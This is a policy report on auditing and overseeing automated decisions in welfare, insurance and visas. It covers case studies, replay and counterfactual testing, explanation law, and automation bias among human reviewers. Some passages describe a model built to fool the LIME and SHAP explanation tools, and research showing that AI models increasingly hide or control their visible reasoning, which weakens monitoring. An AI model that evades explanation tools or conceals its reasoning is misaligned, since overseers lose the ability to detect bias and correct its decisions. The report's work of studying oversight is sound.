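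People can therefore name the exact fault in a learned model if it lies in something people chose. Deleting an input is also easy, although other inputs may reveal the same information. Working out whom the fault affected is much harder. The tax authority would have to score every old application twice, with and without the nationality entry, and this would show only whose score had changed, not what an official would have decided.

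Much of the harm came from written law. Officials read the rules as all-or-nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her own small share of the costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. The model influenced which parents were investigated, but parents selected by a hand-written rule would have faced the same demands. Carney cites research by the Dutch legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester on why the usual checks on automated welfare systems fail. Bouwmeester's reasons include a lack of transparency, but also political pressure for tougher conditions on benefits, complicated appeal procedures and too little legal aid.

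### nH Predict and care after hospital

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. It compares her with the records of about six million earlier patients. The company that developed it, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, since 2020.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer used nH Predict's predictions to cut off payment while patients' doctors were still recommending care, and that it knew the model was wrong about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide for planning care and that clinicians decide what to cover under Medicare's criteria.

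The 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If the insurer made 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 of them and win 180. The error rate across all refusals could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The appeals show that some refusals were wrong, but they are almost no help in estimating how often the model is wrong.

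Official findings are narrower than the allegations. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. These figures do not show that nH Predict caused the rise. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, without deciding whether any of the allegations were true. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and the case moved on to the exchange of documents. Those claims depend largely on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise that clinicians would make the decisions, so a court could settle them without establishing how accurate the model is.

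### The six cases side by side

| System | Fault | How long it ran | Who exposed it | What they needed to see | Could they name and correct the exact fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income that the law assessed by the fortnight | Over 4 years | Recipients, a tribunal member, legal aid lawyers | Pay records and the statute | Yes, and the government could list the affected debts |
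| Arkansas home care | Left out diabetes problems and mishandled cerebral palsy | At least 2 years | Legal aid lawyers | The formula, the software's results and testimony | Yes |
| PxDx | Reportedly refused claims without a look at the file | Over 10 years | Journalists and former staff | Internal records | Yes, but Cigna denies the fault |
| Rotterdam | Raised scores for women, parents and people with poor Dutch | About 4 years | City auditors, then journalists | The trained model and its data | Only as a pattern across many people |
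| Dutch childcare benefits | Used nationality as an input | Several years | Parents, lawyers, journalists, politicians and a regulator | The list of inputs | Yes for the input, no for its effect on each family |
| nH Predict | Allegedly overrode doctors with poor predictions | Not established | Families and journalists | Internal records, which the lawsuit may produce | Not yet |

The systems with written rules did not fail for a shorter time than the others. PxDx ran the longest of the six and was probably the simplest.

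### Whether the written rules were transparent

None of the three rule-based systems was transparent to the people it affected. Carney writes that by early 2018 any interested Australian could know that Robodebt relied on crude automation, but that the details of the method stayed secret. Arkansas adopted its formula without proper notice, and Cigna's refusal letter gave van Terheyden a vague conclusion instead of the rule behind it.

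*A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022), like Citron's work, describes many systems that keep no record of the basis for a result. The code often mixes legislation with departmental policy, which sometimes contradicts the legislation. Code can also fall behind the law. Carney cites a 2025 finding by Australia's Ombudsman that a department had failed to update its automated system for suspending and cancelling unemployment payments to comply with the law.

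Andrews nevertheless wants governments to use rules for decisions about people, or at least to test other systems against rules. One of her reasons is that rules, unlike machine learning, always give the same result for the same facts. A model that keeps changing can give different results, but a frozen model like Rotterdam's is usually as consistent as rules are. Consistency also does little good when the rule is wrong, as with Robodebt, which made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

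Written rules had an advantage once somebody with the right knowledge saw them. Anyone can state the fault in Robodebt in a sentence, and a court could declare it unlawful for everybody at once. The Arkansas errors were equally specific. But, as in Colorado, the advantage depends on having a statute or original design to compare the code with. Carney imagines a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. Its debts would be just as false, but he doubts that the checks in place at the time would have stopped it without a change of government.

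Identifying a fault also doesn't give anyone the power to correct it. As a tribunal member, Carney identified the fault in Robodebt in March 2017, but the government kept issuing debts.

### Whether machine learning caused the opacity

Of the sources of opacity that Burrell identified, secrecy is found with both rule-based and machine-learning systems. Cigna kept a simple list secret, while Rotterdam eventually gave journalists more of its model than most public bodies release. UnitedHealth has not published the logic of nH Predict, so outsiders can't tell whether it would be hard to understand. The same is true of some WISeR contractors' software. If an organisation could end the opacity by publishing a document, machine learning cannot be the cause.

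Complexity is a separate obstacle, which can be isolated by imagining that each system had been fully disclosed. If Australia had published Robodebt's method in 2015, a benefits lawyer could have spotted the averaging on a first reading. If Cigna had published its list, a doctor could have objected to the entry on vitamin D. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's model had nearly everything and still had to run experiments to find out what it did. In the Dutch case, disclosure would have revealed the nationality input immediately, but not how much it mattered for a particular family. Among the three learned systems, complexity is therefore a proven obstacle in Rotterdam, a likely one in the Dutch case and an open question in nH Predict. It played no comparable part in the three rule-based failures, although very large sets of rules can also be complex.

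To reduce secrecy, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the "business rules and algorithms" of automated systems available to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Publishing the rules alongside the law would give experts most of what they need to check a rule-based system, but to check a learned model they would also need the trained model, suitable data and time to experiment. Carney reports that Australia has still not enacted the legal framework the commission wanted, and that the workings of a new automated scheme could remain secret.

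Six notorious cases can't show which kind of system fails more often. They may also make learned models look more reliable than they are, because these cases are known only because somebody noticed a problem. A person with a false debt can compare it with her payslips, but a person whom a model ranks slightly too high may see only an invitation to an interview and never suspect that the ranking was wrong. Such faults are less likely to reach a newspaper or a court.

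Errors made by machine-learning systems are also harder to correct. Australia could identify the debts that relied on averaging and refund them. If Rotterdam wanted to compensate everyone it had investigated because of a biased score, it would first have to decide what an unbiased score would have been. It could train several replacement models of similar accuracy, and each might produce a different list of people to compensate.

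## Checking a model that nobody can read

Even when nobody can follow a model's logic, an office can rerun an old decision, change a fact in a file to see whether the result changes, or ask a second officer to decide the case again. Auditors and courts can use the same methods if the office has kept the right records and has to hand them over.

### Replaying one decision

Suppose a reviewer refuses the patient's spinal injection, and her appeal comes up eight months later. To find out how the 500-tree ensemble handled her request, an auditor needs these records:

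| Record | In her case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data as they stood that day | Five weeks of physiotherapy, five months of pain, a small clinic | If her clinic has since added a sixth week, a rerun gives 310 trees and the flag looks like a malfunction |
| Model version | The ensemble trained in January | A retrained model may give a different count |
| Threshold | 300 trees | At a threshold of 250, her count would have meant approval |
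| Output | 285 trees, so a flag | The auditor has nothing to compare the rerun with |
| Human action | Who reviewed the file, what they saw, how long they took and the ground for refusal | Nobody can tell whether the reviewer examined the file or just accepted the flag |

The auditor runs the January model on the saved data. If 285 trees output "approve", the log is accurate for this case. If 290 do, the log is wrong or somebody changed the software without recording it. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to record every update to a model, including what changed and how that affects the outputs.

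Language models are harder to replay. To rerun a decision, the office must have saved the instructions and documents it gave the model, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version it used. Many of these models also choose their words partly at random. If an auditor runs the same request 100 times and gets a flag 60 times, the patient has a new ground for complaint, because her result depended on chance.

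A successful replay proves that the software produced the recorded result, but not that the result was right. Robodebt would have passed this check, because each rerun would have produced the same false debt.

### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor can look for wrong results by writing test files. Some should describe cases that the coverage criteria clearly decide, such as the patient with weak legs, earlier surgery and a specialist's opinion. The office can run these files before launch and after every update. They are especially useful for rare situations, which a sample of real requests might not contain.

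Other tests work even if nobody knows the right answer. An analyst could take 10,000 past requests and add a week of physiotherapy to each. Under the criteria, extra physiotherapy can only help a request, so none should switch from approval to a flag. If 40 do, the model has wrongly judged the original request, the altered one, or both in each of those 40 cases, and the office can learn this without asking a doctor to read a file.

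A matched pair is two files that differ in only one fact, like those the office used to test for a penalty on small clinics. If the software always gives the same result for the same file, any difference in results within a pair must come from the fact that changed. But changing one fact can create a person who could not exist. If an analyst changes an applicant's age from 70 to 30 and leaves 40 years of employment in the file, the analyst learns little about how the software treats real 30-year-olds. Changing the work history too makes the file realistic, but then the analyst can't tell which change mattered.

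An outside auditor also needs permission to do any of this. Sending invented applications to a working visa office could be a crime, so the auditor needs access to a test copy of the software.

### Having a second officer decide again

Constructed files show how a model responds to particular facts, but not how often real decisions are wrong. To estimate the error rate, the office can have independent officers decide a random sample of real cases again without knowing the first result. The sample has to include refusals. Canada's blind test covered only files that its visa software had approved.

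In the worked case, the learned model and its reviewers produce 4,475 refusals a year, of which 475 are wrong. If the office draws 300 cases from all 100,000 decisions, it will get about 13 refusals, and the sample will contain no wrongful refusals nearly one time in four. If it draws 300 cases from the refusals alone, it should find about 32 wrongful ones, and could conclude that roughly 7% to 14% of its refusals are wrong.

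The second officers also make mistakes, which matter most when the model's errors are rare. A sample of 2,000 automatic approvals should contain about 22 invalid requests. If the doctor who checks them misjudges only 2% of the valid requests, she will wrongly flag about 40. A second doctor could review only the flagged files, about 62 in all, and correct nearly all of those 40 mistakes, provided the two doctors don't tend to make the same ones.

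### How many cases to check

If a system is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this comes to 95%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate.

| Error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting an error | Cases needed if the errors to be found are in a group making up 2% of applicants |
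|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 150,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger because a random sample of 300 applicants includes only about six members of the group. Getting about 300 members that way would mean checking 15,000 files, which would take 5,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The office could instead draw 300 cases directly from the group and check them in 100 hours. But it would need to know who belongs to the group, which is difficult if the group is defined by, say, first language and the office doesn't record it. The office also has to think of checking that group. Amsterdam did not look for a gap between full-time parents and other applicants until its correction for nationality had widened that gap.

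Finding at least one error is a low standard for a sample. If 1% of the model's 91,250 automatic approvals are wrong, that is more than 900 invalid approvals, yet a sample of 300 will contain no errors about one time in 20. If the sample contains three errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 190 to 2,600 invalid approvals a year.

Comparing error rates between groups takes even more cases. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong for patients from large clinics and 15% are wrong for patients from small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the office would need to recheck about 700 refusals from each group.

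### Why some cases need checking after launch

*Drift* is a change in the applicants, their paperwork or the law that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. Suppose a consultant teaches doctors which phrases in a letter lead to approval, and the model now automatically approves 1,800 invalid requests a year that it used to flag. Flags fall from 8,750 to 6,950 and patients wait less, so the office's statistics seem to improve. But the share of automatic approvals that are invalid rises from 1.1% to 3%.

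Reviewers would not notice, because they see only what the model flags. The office would also have to send them some of the approved files. It could pick 50 at random each week, after approval so that no patient had to wait. It would then expect to find about seven invalid requests per quarter before the change and about 20 afterwards, a rise that chance would rarely produce. Checking 2,600 files a year would take about 870 hours, adding 30% to the reviewers' work under the learned model. The office has to choose the files at random because staff who pick suspicious-looking files will tend to look for the old tricks.

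Updates need a different check. Before replacing the model, the office can run the same 10,000 requests through the old and new versions. If 300 switch from a flag to an approval and 280 switch the other way, the total number of flags falls by only 20, but 580 patients would get a different result.

### Two explanations of the same flag

A patient cannot learn from these tests why the software flagged her request, so offices use post-hoc explanations. The ICO distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single result, from global ones, which describe the model as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) match these types to people's purposes. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system may need a global explanation. A doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction needs a local one at that moment, and a person contesting a result needs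 one afterwards.

*Feature attribution* divides a result among the facts in the file. A common method, SHAP, feeds facts to the model in different orders and averages the effect of each. When it leaves a fact out, it fills the gap with values from other patients' files. Suppose this gives the following counts for the patient, with the rest of her file unchanged:

| Facts fed to the model | Trees that output "approve" |
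|---|---|
| Neither physiotherapy nor clinic size | 385 |
| Her five weeks of physiotherapy only | 335 |
| Her small clinic only | 365 |
| Both | 285 |

Adding physiotherapy first lowers the count by 50, and adding the clinic then lowers it by another 50. Adding the clinic first lowers the count by 20, and adding physiotherapy then lowers it by 80. The averages are 65 for physiotherapy and 35 for the clinic, so the office tells her that physiotherapy counted against her almost twice as much.

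A *counterfactual explanation* instead describes a change that would have led to a different result. If she had done six weeks of physiotherapy, 310 trees would have output "approve" and the software would have approved her request.

The two explanations give different numbers because they make different comparisons. The attribution compares her with other patients, many of whom did eight weeks or more, and attributes a loss of 65 trees to physiotherapy. The counterfactual compares her with herself one week later, and the sixth week adds only 25 trees.

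### How true explanations can mislead

Suppose a larger clinic would also have got her approved, with 340 trees. The office could tell her about the sixth week and leave out the clinic. Its letter would be true, but she would not learn about the penalty she had the best reason to challenge. An office can avoid this by reporting several counterfactuals, including one for any fact that the law does not mention.

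A counterfactual can also become out of date. If the office retrains the model while she does another week of physiotherapy, six weeks may no longer be enough. The office could promise to honour its explanation for a few months, even if the model changes.

Attributions are also open to manipulation, because filling gaps with other people's data can create files unlike any the model will meet in practice. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that classified real defendants by race but switched to harmless facts when it received the artificial files that two popular explanation tools generate. The tools' explanations therefore hid the use of race. An honest office would not build such a model, but the experiment shows that an auditor can't rely on an attribution supplied by the organisation under audit.

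Even an accurate attribution describes a calculation without justifying it. McDermid and colleagues point out that a fact gets a large weight because it improved results in training, so any justification has to come from the people who chose the data and the goal. They also warn that explanations contribute to unjustified trust when they look more rigorous than they are. The ICO advises organisations to tell both staff and the people affected that attribution tools do not give a full picture of a black-box model.

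Counterfactuals are better suited to appeals than attributions are. An auditor with the saved model can confirm in seconds that a sixth week would have changed the result, whereas an attribution depends on which other patients' data was used to fill in the missing values.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text may not give the real reason for a flag, though an official could be tempted to treat it as one. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models before their release. They found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)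 reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both trends to how developers build models. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing their reasoning down. Training by reward or on text that other models wrote can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

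This research is mainly about autonomous agents that might do something harmful, not software that reads doctors' letters, but it is a good reason not to file a chain of thought as the record of how a model reached a result. An office can test a chain of thought with matched pairs of letters. If it runs 1,000 pairs that differ only in the size of the clinic, and the result changes in 50 pairs without the reasoning mentioning the clinic, the reasoning has left out a factor that affected the result.

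### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the firm said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

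A Vienna court asked an expert what she would need, and he said she should have her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the firm to add a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a woman whose data a firm had processed automatically was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to that data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The complexity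 of the system did not excuse the firm from explaining it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

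The ruling restricts black boxes less than the one on air passengers does, because an office can produce counterfactuals for a model that nobody can read. An attribution may be harder to defend as an account of the principles "actually applied" if the method only approximates them. But a patient who receives only the counterfactual about the sixth week would still not know about her clinic. A judge who receives the secret model faces the same 15,000 questions as the patient would, so she needs an expert and a way to run tests.

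The right also applies only to automated decisions, as the Regulation defines them. If a reviewer issues the final refusal, the office may argue that it does not have to give such an explanation.

### The AI Act's later start dates

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, that article gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person made the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims and examine visa applications. The Act also requires these systems to log events automatically, which would supply part of the record needed for a replay.

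However, the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the systems on that list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems has been postponed, so it is doubtful that a refused applicant can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

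High-risk systems already in use when the duties start generally have to comply only after a significant design change, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that a supplier can keep selling an existing model as long as its design stays the same. A public authority could therefore launch an opaque model in 2027, leave its design unchanged and have until August 2030 to comply. This gives it a reason to avoid changes that drift may require.

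The amended Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documents about a system through the national authority that supervises AI. These bodies could use the documents to investigate a pattern of refusals that no single applicant could see. But this power covers documents that the Act requires, and many of those do not have to exist yet.

### Canadian and American duties

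Canada already imposes several of these duties on federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to tell people before a decision that it will use an automated system, to give them a meaningful explanation afterwards, and to publish its impact assessment. The Secretariat also requires departments to document the decisions their systems make. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a department can't avoid them by having an officer sign the refusal.

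Systems with an impact level of 2 or more also need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The visitor visa system is at level 2. Since 2023, departments have had to publish at least a summary of the review before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The department launched the visa system in 2018, too early for this rule to let outsiders question its review before the software handled any applications.

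The Directive gives outsiders less access to the software. Its rules on releasing source code exempt code that processes secret data and anything exempt under Canada's freedom of information law. A visa applicant can therefore read the impact assessment but not the rules used to sort her file. The government has since reviewed the Directive for a fourth time and planned to publish an amended text in 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

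In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as access to government services. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before launch, impact assessments, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements for a particular system.

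The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, and it doesn't entitle a refused applicant to see or test the model. She has to rely on the law governing the programme, freedom of information requests or a constitutional claim like the one a federal court allowed Houston's teachers to pursue. EFF had to sue before it obtained the records on Medicare's WISeR pilot.

### Where testing can replace reading

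Testing a model is a better way to find out how often it is wrong than reading it. Amsterdam's officials could read every curve in Smart Check and still needed a live trial to discover whom it wrongly flagged. A patient who only wants to know whether the office had her facts right does not need a readable model either, because good records are enough.

Tests are much weaker at finding faults that nobody suspects. If a file contains 40 facts, an auditor can change each one separately in 40 tests. But there are 780 possible pairs of facts and 9,880 sets of three, and many of the facts can take dozens of values. A computer can run all the tests, but someone still has to work out which of the thousands of differences in the model's decisions are unjustified. An official reading a short decision tree has to consider only the combinations that the tree uses.

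Tests also cannot give an applicant a rule to argue against. Even if a matched-pair test proved that the ensemble penalises small clinics and a court ordered the office to stop, the office, like Rotterdam, would have no single line to correct.

ICO advises organisations that use social or demographic data to favour readable models and avoid black boxes. It also describes a compromise, in which an organisation decides with a readable model and runs a black-box "challenger" alongside it for comparison. The invented office could use its points score for decisions and have a doctor examine a sample of the files on which the ensemble disagrees. If the ensemble was right about one kind of patient, the office could add a line to the score. ICO warns that once a challenger's results influence decisions, the organisation should document and explain it to the same standard as the main model.

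Checking also takes staff time. If the office rechecks 2,600 automatic approvals and 300 refusals a year, plus 300 cases from each of five small groups, staff would spend about 1,470 hours on 4,400 files. That is roughly half the time the ensemble saves compared with the hand-written rules. The points score would need most of the same checks, since reading it would not reveal every wrongful refusal either. But reviewers would handle only 650 more files a year with the score than with the ensemble. If the office has to recheck more than 650 extra files because nobody can read the ensemble, the ensemble no longer saves staff time compared with the score. Its remaining advantage would be that it wrongly refuses 75 fewer patients and makes 750 fewer wait.

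## Whether a human reviewer restores control

Rechecking a sample of files shows an office how often it makes mistakes, but it doesn't help patients outside the sample. Many offices therefore also require a person to make every refusal, though the software may approve requests by itself. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, uses the same rule. Its software "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone. Canada's visitor visa system and Medicare's WISeR pilot also follow versions of this rule.

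### Why only a person may refuse

The rule makes sense when a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval. If the invented office wrongly approves a spinal injection, it usually loses the price of the injection, while a patient it wrongly refuses may stay in pain. The learned model in the worked case flags 4,750 patients who qualify, and all of them would lose their treatment if every flag were a refusal. If reviewers correctly approve nine in ten of them, 4,275 get their treatment.

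Most coverage requests are valid, so software can speed up most decisions without refusing anyone. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarises an article in which the health law scholar Michelle Mello and three colleagues support automatic approvals for this reason. Private Medicare plans approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023. Automating the clear cases would leave reviewers more time for the complicated ones.

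The patients the software flags still have to wait, and some give up. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* cites a survey in which 82% of physicians said delays can lead patients to abandon treatment. If 5% of the 4,750 qualifying patients gave up, about 240 people would go without care and the office would record no refusals.

Reviewers also can't correct approvals they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Wrongly approving a spinal injection without review mostly wastes money. But if the FDA's software releases a contaminated shipment of seafood, it can harm the people who eat it. An agency facing that risk has to limit automatic approval to the safest cases, so more importers of safe food have to wait.

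### When people follow the software

The approve-only rule protects applicants only if reviewers are willing and able to disagree with a flag. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies create "a false sense of security", which lets agencies adopt faulty software and blame the front-line official when it fails.

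A common explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. These gaps overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with working alone, because correct suggestions probably increased it.

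Training doesn't seem to remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice ChatGPT gave some of the doctors, and this group scored significantly lower.

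People do not defer to computers in every setting, though. In Dutch experiments, participants evaluated teachers using a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. However, they followed negative predictions more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Because of this pattern, called *selective adherence*, a reviewer can disagree with the software quite often and still let its worst mistakes through. The pattern did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

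Reviewers may also fail to notice that a system discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. A fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025). This suggests that an office worried about bias will reduce it more by fixing the model than by telling reviewers to watch for it.

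### When reviewers know something the software doesn't

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County have seen the county's 1-to-20 risk score for most families. The system marks the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop one. After the launch, the county discovered a fault that had made some facts about families appear as zero, so screeners had been seeing wrong scores.

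De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this scoring error to test whether screeners noticed wrong scores. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch and compared the scores on screen with the correct ones. Screeners investigated 66% of the reports marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, since investigators offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited and to only 15% of the others.

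The screeners did less well when a risk score was too high, which is the error most like a mistaken flag in an authorisation office. They still investigated more than half of the families marked by mistake, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. Below the highest scores, they did not clearly discount scores that were too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners caught errors partly because they could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves. The screeners had also done the job for years without a score. Staff hired after the launch might not have learned to judge a case on their own, so an office can't assume its reviewers will stay as good as they were in the first year.

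*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to discuss new reports. The teams could see the score for some families, chosen at random, but not for the others. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children. The researchers used hospital records to see how the children fared.

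Children whose families had been assigned to the score did better on an index of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. These children also had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, though the evidence for this is a little weaker (p = 0.068).

The teams did not achieve this by following the score. With or without it, they investigated about 30% of families, and seeing it did not lead them to choose more families with high scores, but they did choose different families. Among the children they investigated, the share found to have injuries rose from about 6% to 11%. The score summarised a family's history and contained nothing about the current report, which the team had heard in full before looking at the score. The teams' notes suggest that the summary helped them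 consider how the new report fitted the family's history. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They conclude that people using the score would outperform the score alone. This conclusion is a little strong, because they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm and then found no statistically clear difference in children's health. The fairness estimates favour people more clearly, since following the score alone would have sent investigators to many more Hispanic and low-income families.

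*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a less favourable result from a bail trial, in which showing a judge the recommendations of a risk assessment tool did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made the decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, however, found that most judges in another bail system did worse when they overrode the algorithm. Whether a person improves on software evidently depends on the person, the software and the information each has.

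People also reject good advice. In an experiment with caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, those without a chatbot answered 49% of difficult questions correctly. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher, at about 76%, among those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. They still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

In the invented office, a reviewer is most useful when she has information the model lacks. She might open the patient's scan, or phone the clinic and learn that the sixth week of physiotherapy finished yesterday, which would give her a reason to overrule the flag. If she sees only the 40 facts the model used, she can still check them against the coverage criteria, but she is less likely to find something the model missed. A reviewer with two minutes per file will probably not open the scan or phone the clinic.

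### How an office can spot rubber-stamping

Suppose the invented office's reviewers confirm 90% of flags regardless of merit. The model still flags 4,000 requests that fail the legal test and 4,750 that pass it. Suppose also that 5% of wrongly refused patients appeal and that they all win. The table compares these reviewers with the careful ones assumed so far, who refuse every failing request they see and 10% of the passing ones.

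| Result per year | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who confirm 90% of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags confirmed | 51% | 90% |
| Entitled patients refused | 475 | 4,275 |
| Refusals that are wrong | 11% | 54% |
| Wrongful refusals in a random sample of 300 refusals | about 32 | about 163 |
| Successful appeals | about 24 | about 214 |

The hand-written rules with careful reviewers led to only 1,425 wrongful refusals. An office that bought the better model but let its reviewers become careless would therefore make three times as many wrongful refusals as before, even though a person signed every refusal.

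The share of flags that reviewers confirm is the easiest of these figures to collect. Careful reviewers would confirm a high share if the model were very precise. But if the office knows from testing that only 46% of flags are correct, reviewers who confirm 90% must be wrongly confirming at least 44% of all flags, or 3,875 patients. The WISeR physicians in Texas approved more than half of the requests held for their review, so they were not simply signing refusals.

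Review time can show that nobody read the files, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each PxDx refusal. Longer times are harder to interpret, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and a proper review can be short if she only has to confirm that a scan is missing. Comparing times for different outcomes helps. If reviewers take three minutes to agree with a flag and 25 to overrule one, perhaps because only overruling requires a written reason, the review process gives them a strong incentive to agree.

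A blind second decision on a sample of refusals is the best evidence, because it directly measures how many were wrongful. The office can also test whether the flag causes refusals. It could take 200 old files that two doctors agree meet the criteria, attach a false flag to 100 of them at random, and give all 200 to the reviewers as an exercise. If the reviewers refuse 10 of the unflagged files and 40 of the flagged ones, the flag accounts for about 30 refusals.

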